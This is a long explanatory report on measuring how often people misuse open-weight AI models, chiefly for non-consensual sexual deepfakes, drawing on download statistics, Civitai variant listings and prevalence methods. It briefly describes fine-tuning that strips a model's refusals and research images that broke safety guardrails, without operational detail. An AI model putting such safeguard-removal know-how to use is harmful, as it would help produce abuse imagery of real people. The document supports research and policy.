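# Estimating how common misuse is among users of openly distributed AI models

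## What is being estimated, and why it is hard to observe

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine what it produces. Some people use these models to cause harm, and governments, developers and researchers would like to know how many. In November 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the example of a regulator deciding where to intervene first (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*). The regulator wants to track how widely people use an open-weight model to make sexual abuse imagery, but cannot get this information from the developer, who does not have it either.

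Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of a real adult made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the abuse of a person under eighteen, and some legal definitions include imagery of children who do not exist. Phishing, hacking, disinformation and any other use of a downloaded model to commit or prepare a harmful act are hard to count for the same reason.

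### Why a download ends the developer's view

With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can record which account sent each prompt and what answer it received. It can also run a second program over the prompts to pick out requests for illegal material, and close the accounts that keep trying. Even Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations cannot definitively establish what a user intends, according to a report on monitoring AI systems after release by the US standards institute, NIST (2026). But the company can count all the prompts in its log, so if it finds 500 abusive ones, it knows whether they were among a million or a billion.

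When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the prompts need not leave that computer, and nobody else need see the outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can release safety filters alongside a model, but these are separate programs that users can switch off. It also explains that users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals or add abilities that the developer left out, and users can share the result as a new variant.

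No one can recall copies of a model once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o, a model it hosted, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

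Some developers ask users for contact details and make them accept a list of forbidden uses before they can download a model. This gives the developers a record of who downloaded it. As Mai and colleagues point out, this process does nothing to enforce the list afterwards, and anyone who gets a copy from a friend or a file-sharing site never appears in the record.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It states that once a model has been downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass it on. It suggests proxies, such as watching what abusers attempt on comparable hosted systems and checking the variants that people post publicly, but acknowledges that these do not fully replace direct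 observation. When another company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it, a log does exist. However, NIST, citing a survey of developers' disclosures called the Foundation Model Transparency Index, says that developers learn about such use only if the deploying company monitors it and passes the information back.

### Misusers, misuses, victims and harm

Even if the missing log existed, there would be several things to count, and people debating open models in public easily switch from one to another.

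| Quantity | What goes on top (numerator) | What it is divided by (denominator) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or misusers per user | People who misused the model in a stated period | People who used it in that period |
| Misuses per use | Harmful outputs or requests | All outputs or requests |
| Total misuses | Harmful outputs or requests | Nothing |
| Victims | People harmed | Nothing |
| Severity, or harm per misuse | Total harm | Misuses |

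The share of users who misuse a model and the total number of misuses can rank models differently. Suppose one model has ten million users, and 0.1% of them misuse it five times each in a year. That makes 10,000 misusers and 50,000 misuses. Suppose a second model has 20,000 users, and 20% of them misuse it at the same rate. That makes 4,000 misusers and 20,000 misuses. Prevalence is 200 times higher for the second model, but the first accounts for 2.5 times as many misuses. A regulator who could investigate only one of them would have to decide which number mattered, and would also need to know how bad each misuse was and how much of the misuse would have happened anyway with other tools.

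Real data are messier, mostly because researchers have to work with whatever unit a platform exposes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. They identified 24,105 abusive images and videos and 16,876 requests. These counts don't show how many people were involved, because about 91% of posts on the board are anonymous and forty requests from one person look the same as one request each from forty people.

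The researchers could follow only posters who used a name. Among these, 61 had posted at least five abusive items. Together they accounted for 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one of them had posted 780. The group averaged about 82 items per person, but the ten most active members posted nearly two-thirds of the group's items, so few members were close to that average. When a few people post so much of the abusive material, a low prevalence of misuse among users is compatible with a large amount of abuse.

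Victims have to be counted separately from items. Celebrities appear in 44% of the items, and Cui and colleagues could distinguish 2,700 different celebrities, or roughly four items for each. The other 56% depict people who are not famous, and they describe these items as spread over far more people, each appearing in only a few, but give no total.

The board has no data on how many people used the same models during the same 41 days to make harmless content, such as landscapes, so it provides no denominator for a rate of misuse. This matters when interpreting a kind of figure often cited in the debate about open models. Using a commercial detector, Cui and colleagues attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, a line of open-weight image generators, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. The *International AI Safety Report*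 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. These findings concern the share of abuse that comes from open models, not the share of open-model use that is abuse, which could be one image in ten or one in a million without contradicting either finding.

The numerator also depends on how misuse is defined. In England and Wales it is an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. US federal law, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, punishes distributing such an image but not creating or possessing it. Someone who makes one such image of a colleague and shows it to nobody is therefore a misuser by the English standard but not by the federal one, and people like this may well be the largest group. An estimate of prevalence means little without a definition of the act, a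 population and a period. In the same population, the share who have ever done something can be several times the share who did it last month.

### People who never download anything

Mai and colleagues distinguish a tool, which the user runs and configures, from a service, which someone else runs and the user reaches through an app or website. People who use a tool are direct users of a model and have the model file and the hardware to run it. People who use a service are indirect users and may not know which model produces the pictures.

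For sexual imagery, the indirect group is probably much larger. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, covers 181 websites that turn an uploaded picture of a real person into a sexualised one. Between December 2025 and March 2026, these sites together drew an average of more than 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest alone drew over nine million. Operators typically build such tools on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and visitors don't have to download a model themselves. Most sites offer a few free images and then charge, sometimes as little as a dollar a picture.

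The 40 million visitors are not all misusers. Some look and leave, and some upload photographs of themselves. The list of sites also includes face-swapping, clothes-changing and general image-editing tools, which people can use for abuse or for innocent purposes. Adding up visitors site by site can also count the same person more than once. On the other hand, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked only at sites that ordinary search engines can find, and it considers the true ecosystem substantially larger. The Institute did not set out to measure how much abuse takes place.

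Indirect use distorts the most obvious estimate, the amount of misuse found divided by the number of downloads. An operator may download a model once and let a million customers make images with it. Any misuse by those customers is counted in the numerator, but the denominator includes only one download, so the ratio is far too high. If the researcher leaves the customers out of both, the ratio covers only people who run models at home and excludes most of the people a regulator would worry about.

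The same division of labour exists without a company as intermediary. On the 4chan board, those who ask for images generally lack the skill to make them, and a smaller group with the hardware and know-how generates them. Each study has to decide and state whether someone who only asks counts as a "user" of the model. Tse and colleagues describe a similar dependence among four tiers of possible misusers: ordinary people with off-the-shelf software, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. A capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and release the result for ordinary users to download, so more people can use a stripped model than are able to make one.

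### Rare misuse and imperfect detectors

Even with the right population, researchers have to decide which cases are misuse, usually with a classifier, a keyword search or a survey question. All of these methods misclassify some cases. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diagnostic tests and have worked out how it affects estimates of prevalence.

Two numbers describe a test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Write *p* for the true prevalence. Flags then come from two places, true cases that the test catches and innocent ones that it flags by mistake:

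observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose that one user in a thousand misuses a model, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 users, the detector flags 90 of the 100 misusers and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 other users. These 1,089 flags give an observed rate of about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. About 8% of the flagged users (90 of 1,089) are misusers. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, the positive predictive value, as sensitivity × *p* divided by the observed rate, where *p* is the true rate.

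One can run the identity backwards to recover *p*. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In one worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

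The correction is even less reliable when misuse is rare, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity can double the estimate or push it below zero. With the observed rate of 1.089%, the formula returns the true 0.1% if specificity is exactly 99%, but 0.21% if specificity is 99.1%. At 98.9%, the result is slightly negative, which is impossible and means that the assumed figures cannot all be right. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points either way, with 95% confidence, would require running the detector on about 38,000 people known to be innocent, and nobody has such a list for the users of a downloaded model.

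Labeling errors distort estimates less where misuse is common. Cui and colleagues checked 200 of the videos from the 4chan board by hand, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203 as abusive. That shortcut probably mislabeled few videos, perhaps 160, but it would be ridiculous on a general-purpose video site. The error in their detector of requests is harder to assess. The detector was right on 95% of 200 sampled posts, which would imply some 4,000 wrong labels among the 80,366 posts, compared with 16,876 requests found. But overall accuracy mixes sensitivity with specificity, so a reader cannot tell whether the true number of requests is higher or lower.

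### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds no misuse can still be used to estimate an upper bound on its prevalence. By the rule of three, when no case appears among *n* people sampled at random, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. If a fraction *p* of the population are misusers, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

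Finding no misuse in a sample of 1,000 users is compatible with a prevalence of up to 0.3%, and finding none in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with up to 0.1%. For a model with ten million users, 0.1% is 10,000 people.

The rule assumes that the search detects every misuser in the sample. If it detects only one in ten, which is plausible when the method is to ask people whether they have committed a crime, the bound grows tenfold to 30/*n*, and finding no misusers in the sample of 3,000 rules out only a prevalence above 1%.

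Random sampling is the harder condition to meet, because nobody has a list of a downloaded model's users. Researchers instead study the users they can observe. Cui and colleagues chose 4chan partly because it is large and openly accessible, and they note that their study does not cover private communities or commercial nudification services. Participants in NIST's workshops identified this habit, the "streetlight effect", as a major challenge for monitoring AI generally. A sample from an abuse forum will overstate the prevalence of misuse among all users, probably enormously, and a sample of developers who publish their projects under their own names will understate it. Correcting either bias requires some outside knowledge of how the sampled users differ from the rest.

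The available evidence is indirect. It includes download counts and listings of modified models on hosting sites, internet scans for exposed servers, decoys that record what strangers try to do with them, and surveys that ask people what they have done. Hotline reports, seized devices and court cases provide evidence of misuse that someone noticed, and companies that log their users' prompts publish records of the abuse they find.

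## Hugging Face download counts as a measure of how many people use a model

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's own data. An open-weight model's download count there is the obvious denominator for a rate of misuse, but it measures requests to a server. Estimating the number of people from those requests requires several assumptions, each of which can change the result substantially.

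### What the hub counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, often with several large weight files and a small text file, config.json, that describes the model's structure. If the hub counted every file, one person downloading one model could be counted a dozen times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub instead counts each request for certain "query files", by default config.json and a few similar ones, as one download.

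Hugging Face's download count includes HEAD requests as well as GET requests. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request fetches only details such as the file's size. Programs often send HEAD requests to check whether a saved copy is still current, so a program can add to the count every time it starts without fetching the weights again.

Counting requests for particular "query files" can make a model's download count too high or too low. In GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on home computers, every file counts, so someone who copies a whole folder of compressed versions registers many downloads. A folder without a recognised query file can show no downloads even if people are fetching its weights, according to one answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download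 Stats* says that everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes counts as a single download. Hugging Face does not do this for models, and its *Publisher Analytics* states that the download figures it gives to publishers "are not deduplicated by user".

The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search software uses to compare pieces of text. The AI Wire reports that it was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had grown to 13 million users in 2025, which makes about 119 downloads of this model for every registered user. People can download most models without registering, but software must be making nearly all of these downloads.

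### The deduplicated data

The best attempt to clean up the download counts is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Some of the team work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

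The public count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 over seven months is about 70% of that five-year total for 851,000 models. The two figures are in different units. Traffic to the hub has grown since August 2025, but that growth is unlikely to be the main reason the share is so high.

Even the cleaned figure doesn't accurately measure how many people use a model. A company server that fetches a model every morning still adds 365 downloads a year. Longpre and colleagues also found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attributed to outdated software that keeps loading them. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

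Longpre and colleagues' remedy is a "rolling window" filter, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This is sensible for tracking which developers are gaining ground, but it would be a poor choice for estimating misuse because it excludes people who download and use older versions. Stable Diffusion dates from 2022, yet Cui and colleagues traced many of the 4chan board's synthetic images to it. Longpre and colleagues call download metrics "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for broad trends and relative popularity.

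### Errors in both directions

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 leading open language models, mainly through public download counts. They note that these counts can be too high or too low. Automated software tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate them, particularly for small models. They say a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and programmers load it more often in automated tests. Misuse per download would therefore look much lower for the small model even if the same share of its users misused it.

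Download counts also miss some users. A company may serve all its customers from a single download, and cloud providers store copies too. People also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope, a hub popular in China, and Civitai, where people who make images get model variants, including ones for deepfakes. Leaving these users out of the denominator makes the estimated rate of misuse too high, whereas counting automated traffic as users makes it too low.

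Repackaged copies make a model's users especially hard to count because they split them across many pages. Volunteers and small companies compress models or convert them for popular programs, and many people download only the converted version. According to The AI Wire, Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its language models to the GGUF file format. Some copies of language models also have their safety training removed.

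The effect may be just as large for video. Longpre and colleagues list the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. The list includes a copy of Wan 2.1 repackaged for the image and video program ComfyUI, but not Alibaba's own upload of Wan 2.1. Cui and colleagues attributed most of the 4chan board's videos to Wan, so dividing that abuse by the downloads on Alibaba's page would leave out many users. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues add downloads of adapted models to the original's total. This includes the missing users, but someone who downloads three versions is counted three times.

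Estimating prevalence also requires knowing how many people used a model in a given period, but download counts measure only the requests made in that period. Someone who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2023 and has used it every day since adds nothing to the 2026 count, while someone who downloaded it that year, tried it once and deleted it adds at least one.

### Whether downloads at least track use

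Lambert and Brand reply that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. They mainly compare downloads with the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to models hosted by many companies. Chinese models overtook American ones on both measures in the summer of 2025, so the reply seems fair on the question of which country's models lead.

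In the same paper's figures, downloads and OpenRouter usage agree much less closely for individual developers. Meta's Llama family was still second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, but its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. (OpenRouter supplied only each month's top ten open models, so zero means that no Llama model made the list.) Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January 2026 it had 27.2% of the tokens without a corresponding rise in downloads. Longpre and colleagues had also considered using OpenRouter but decided against it because its selection of models and its customer base are limited. Agreement with OpenRouter is therefore only modest support for the download figures.

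The bigger problem is that we can't work out the number of downloads per user from a correlation. Downloads and users would correlate perfectly if every model had exactly three downloads per user, or if every model had exactly 300. Someone comparing Chinese and American models doesn't need to know the number, but it is needed to estimate the share of users who misuse a model.

"Likes", which people give a model by clicking a button, don't show how many people use it either. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared likes with downloads across 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. Likes presumably exclude most automated traffic, but they also exclude everyone who uses a model without clicking the button.

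### From a million downloads to a number of users

An invented example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that the public page for an image model records one million downloads in a year, and that investigators know of 500 people who ran the model themselves that year to make abusive images. The number of people who ran the model is then

users = downloads × share made by people ÷ downloads per person ÷ share of users who got the model from this page

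| Assumption or result | Few users | Middle | Many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads made by people | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Downloads per person | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of users who got the model from this page | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| People who ran the model | 5,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Known misusers as a share of them | 10% | 0.25% | 0.05% |

In the middle column, people made 300,000 of the downloads, with each person downloading the model three times, which gives 100,000 people. Another 100,000 got the model elsewhere, so the total is 200,000 users. Depending on the total number of users, the same 500 misusers could be one user in ten or one in two thousand.

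These inputs are guesses, but even the first column isn't unreasonable. It implies 200 downloads per user, and the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 119 downloads for every registered user on Hugging Face, most of whom have probably never used the model. In the last column the errors happen to cancel, so the number of users equals the number of downloads. Anyone who divides misusers by raw downloads is in effect assuming that the errors always cancel.

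The table covers only people who ran the model themselves. If one of them operates an app with three million customers, the last column has four million direct and indirect users, and the 500 known misusers are 0.0125% of them. That figure leaves out any misusers among the customers, because nobody in this example has looked for them. Each of these percentages is a minimum for its column, since the 500 includes only misusers whom someone has found.

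Comparing two similar models is easier. If two image models of the same size and age attract similar automated traffic and copying, those errors roughly cancel when one rate is divided by the other. Lambert and Brand use this idea in their Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same number of days after release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, which is good evidence that it was unusually popular for its size but doesn't show how many people used it.

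### Gated downloads and request logs

A model's developer can estimate its number of users better than an outsider can. For an extra fee, Hugging Face gives publishers on its top business plan a log of every request, with the time, type of request, country, software used and a scrambled identifier. The identifier represents the person's account if they were logged in and their IP address if not. The developer could discard HEAD requests and requests from recognisable test software, then count the remaining identifiers.

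Counting internet addresses gives only a rough count of people, since an office may share one address and a rented cloud machine may get a new one each time it starts. Gated models avoid this problem because people have to log in and accept conditions before downloading. Suppose the log in the example above listed 100,000 people. If between a quarter and all of the model's users got it from this page, it would have 100,000 to 400,000 users, and the known misusers would be 0.125% to 0.5% of them. The highest estimate is four times the lowest, compared with 200 times in the table.

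Few downloads come with information about the user. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, and models that also required users to share information about themselves made up 1.2%. Models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy made up 9.7%, and models with no documented licence made up 31.2%.

Forms and logs also don't record what people do with a model after downloading it. Two people in the same country who download the same image model with the same program leave nearly identical log entries, even if one designs book covers and the other makes sexual images of a classmate. A signed licence shows only that someone agreed not to make such images.

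### Published research as documented use

Academic research is one of the few settings where people who download open models report what they did with them. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers mentioning each of eight families of open language models. They kept a paper only if its authors had done something that required the model's weights, and they supported each classification with a quotation from the paper. This left 258 papers published between 2019 and 2024, or 242 after removing duplicates.

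About 67% of the papers involved fine-tuning. One team, for example, trained several open models on a chemistry dataset, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. In 27% of the papers, researchers examined a model's internal workings, and in an overlapping 27%, they compressed a model so that it needed less memory or computing power. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to half.

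These figures are shares of well-cited papers, and Miller and colleagues state that these figures cannot support conclusions about use outside published research. Academics are overrepresented because they publish more. A business that runs a model on its own invoices, or a hobbyist who makes pictures with one, has no reason to write a paper about it. The study therefore shows that a variety of legitimate work depends on the weights, but not what fraction of all use that work represents.

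Counting the papers that mention a model gives a rough check on download counts. Llama-2 ranked 75th among the most-downloaded language models when Miller and colleagues chose their sample, and 522 papers with at least two citations mentioned it in the title or abstract. The first Qwen family ranked 15th, with 35 such papers. Some of that difference must arise because Chinese researchers use other hubs and the corpus is mostly in English, but download rank was clearly a poor guide to how much published research mentioned a model.

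The papers also show that misusers would be hard to identify from technical behaviour alone. Fine-tuning, the most common research use, can also remove a model's refusals. In one reviewed paper, researchers made images that let them control a model's output more than 80% of the time, including by breaking its safety guardrails. They were studying the model's vulnerabilities, but their prompts and outputs would have looked much like an attacker's.

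## Deepfake model variants on Civitai

Downloading a model variant made for one narrow purpose gives more of a hint about the user's intent than downloading a general-purpose image model, because the uploader usually states what the variant is for. Most variants on Civitai, the most active site for sharing them, are small add-on files made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The maker leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small extra set on pictures of, say, one actress. Anyone who loads the file alongside the original model can generate new pictures of her.

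*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) is the fullest attempt to infer misuse from such listings. It defines a deepfake variant as one intended to depict an identifiable person, whether or not the pictures are sexual. The researchers used names, tags, descriptions and download counts. For ethical reasons, they generated no images themselves.

### Variants with the tag "Celebrity"

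Hawkins and colleagues first collected every variant on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14,908,183 downloads since the site opened in November 2022. They averaged 433 downloads each, but the 100 most popular averaged about 14,300 and accounted for nearly a tenth of the total. Of those 100, 97 depict a woman, one depicts a man and two depict groups.

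The variants came from 2,804 uploaders. About half had posted only one variant, while one had posted 975. The data don't show how many people downloaded the variants or how many downloads each person made, so the 14.9 million downloads could have come from 50,000 people or from five million.

The "celebrity" tag seems to have been a reasonable guide to which variants depict real people. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found Civitai's own "person of interest" flag on 33,804 add-ons in January 2025, or 15.3% of all add-ons on the site. That is close to the number of variants tagged "celebrity", although neither study reports how many carry both labels. The word "celebrity" is used loosely here, since Hawkins and colleagues found a variant of a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

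### One sample, several rates

To estimate what share of variants were deepfakes, Hawkins and colleagues took a second sample that included other kinds of variants. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name (Flux is the newer family, released in August 2024). They dropped those with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

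| Variants sampled | Deepfakes as a share of variants | Deepfakes as a share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 2,280 of 4.42 million a month (0.05%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 75,632 of 2.31 million a month (3.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 759,049 of 8.98 million in total (8.5%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 721,705 of 3.44 million in total (21%) |

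Defenders and critics of open models could each quote a correct figure from this table (0.05% and 35%, respectively). Among Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, the share was higher than either, at 44.3%.

Deepfakes make up a smaller share of downloads than of variants because each one is downloaded less often on average. On Civitai, the sampled Flux deepfakes averaged 665 downloads, compared with about 1,370 for other Flux add-ons. The share of downloads therefore better reflects what other people want than the share of variants, which reflects what uploaders choose to make.

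Neither describes everyone who uses the underlying models. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face together had five million downloads a month. That is more than the total downloads in the Hugging Face sample of Stable Diffusion models, so the sample cannot include both. Adding those five million would cut the deepfake share of downloads from 0.05% to about 0.02%. The Civitai sample covers only add-ons, so it leaves out anyone who runs an image model without one.

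The sampling rules also affect the rates, though it is hard to say by how much. The sample includes 1,884 deepfake variants from Civitai, compared with the 34,439 that have the "Celebrity" tag, because most variants don't name their base model or fell below the cut-off. Deepfake variants are less popular on average, so the cut-off probably removed a larger share of them than of other variants. If so, deepfakes' true share of variants is higher than the table shows. Their share of downloads should be less affected.

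### From a listing to an abusive image

A download leads to NCII only if the variant depicts a real adult, the downloader uses it to make a sexual image, and that adult has not consented. The listings are good evidence only of whom the variant depicts.

Tags are the obvious evidence of sexual purpose. Of the celebrity variants, 4,998 (14.5%) are tagged "sexy", but only 77 (0.2%) are tagged "nude" and 46 (0.1%) "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). An estimate of sexual intent based on the "sexy" tag is therefore about 65 times as high as one based on "nude".

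Civitai's rules help explain the gap. At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, the site prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context" but allowed variants that reproduced their likeness. An uploader could keep a variant online by illustrating it with modest pictures and not mentioning its sexual uses. Some uploaders mentioned them anyway, because they were careless or didn't expect enforcement. One described a variant depicting a pornographic actress as trained on "nsfw" pictures and therefore likely to produce them.

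The "sexy" tag can also produce false positives, since someone could apply it to a swimsuit picture. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman", many of which depict invented characters. The rate is lower for celebrity variants, which could mean that fewer of their makers had sexual images in mind or that more of them hid that intent, and the tags don't show which.

Labelling by hand did not solve the problem. Hawkins and colleagues also classed 257 of the roughly 2,080 deepfake variants in their second sample as sexual, mostly because they depict people who appear in pornography. None of the 130 Flux variants in this group has an explicitly sexual name. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports a wider keyword search, in which over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face matched terms associated with AI-generated NCII and CSAM. Those terms include ordinary words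 such as "realistic" and "girl", and the paper acknowledges that individual terms do not confirm what a model is for.

Even an honest tag would describe only the uploader's purpose. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a user can combine a celebrity variant with a separate model made for pornography. The celebrity variant's description may be innocent, and its maker may have wanted it for film posters. Someone may also download a variant tagged "nude" and never use it.

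One download can also lead to no images or thousands. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that these platforms cannot provide statistics on how much NCII people generate. The 14.9 million downloads they report show a large demand for tools that reproduce real people, mostly women, but don't establish even a minimum number of abusive images.

### What people posted and what they paid for

Civitai also hosts pictures that people made with the variants, which are more direct evidence of use. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers 87,042 models and 2.74 million images posted by December 2023. Civitai had flagged 15.5% of the models as deepfakes of real people, but those models accounted for only 5.5% of the images. Deepfake variants had an average of about 11 images each, compared with 28 for the other variants.

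Those 11 include the sample pictures on a variant's own page, so other people may have posted very few. Celebrity variants averaged 433 downloads a year later, so most downloads clearly left no picture on the site. The downloaders may have made nothing, kept what they made, or posted it somewhere else.

Wei and colleagues also grouped the images by the occupation of the person depicted. Roughly 10% of the about 99,000 images in the ten largest groups had Civitai's NSFW label. The rate was 3% for actors, 10% for actresses and 19% for pornographic performers. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so the labeled images are those that people posted despite the ban and that were still up when the researchers looked. The share could be far higher among images that people never posted.

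In the posted images, people combined deepfake variants with NSFW variants slightly less often than expected by chance, despite the worry about such combinations. Wei and colleagues suspect that users described the sexual content in the prompt instead. Consistent with this, 37% of the site's NSFW images came from models without an NSFW label. A search for suspicious combinations of variants would miss images made this way.

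Wagner and Cetinic analysed more than 40 million images on Civitai and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Not all of this material is abuse of real people. A sexual drawing of an invented adult is not non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and half of the site's models have the tag "character" and a third have "anime".

Paid requests on Civitai are evidence of what users want made. Users can post "bounties" that describe a picture or variant and offer virtual currency to whoever supplies it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 (6.7%) that requested depictions of real people, including 289 that requested depictions of women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly NSFW, which is 0.5% of all bounties.

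The figure of 24 is probably too low. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find deepfake requests, but it refused to process very explicit pictures. They therefore gave it only the title and description of bounties with NSFW example images, and it could not identify anyone recognisable only from a picture. Requesters also had reason to choose modest examples, since Civitai allowed only "work-safe" images of real people. About 62% of all bounties asked for a LoRA add-on, which the requester can keep using in private.

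It is as hard to tell from a request as from a tag whether the person depicted consented. In three bounties the requesters said they wanted pictures of themselves, and in a fourth, after other users objected, the requester said the woman in the examples was his wife. These claims may be true, but Civitai had no procedure for the person depicted to confirm them.

Both the listings and the bounties mostly concern famous people, so their largest limitation is that they reveal little about the abuse of anyone else. Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual variants of specific people among the models that users of the 4chan board had linked to, and almost all depicted female celebrities. Yet most of the abusive images and videos on the board depicted people who were not famous. Training a variant takes around 20 photographs, which are easy to find for an actress, whereas newer tools can undress or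 animate someone from a single photograph. A man who uses these tools on a colleague does not need to train a variant of her, let alone publish one, so a study of listings would not count her.

### The rule changes of 2024 and 2025

Civitai tightened its rules on real people in stages, and each change affected the evidence available to researchers. In August 2024 it banned bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued, so their data are evidence of weak enforcement as well as demand.

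In April 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, had demonetized content showing real people and made it harder to find. According to Wagner and Cetinic, this included removing the "celebrity" tag from some models while leaving the files available. Anyone who repeated the search by Hawkins and colleagues after that would have found fewer variants and might have concluded that supply had fallen.

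The following month Civitai banned the variants altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. A note added to the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), welcomed the decision and said that all 35,000 variants in the study would be removed. If misuse means breaking a site's rules, the ban turned tens of thousands of permitted variants into violations without any change in how people used them.

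Civitai deleted at least 50,000 model variants depicting real people, according to data from Wagner and Cetinic cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This fits the earlier count fairly well, since uploaders were adding almost 2,400 celebrity variants a month in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

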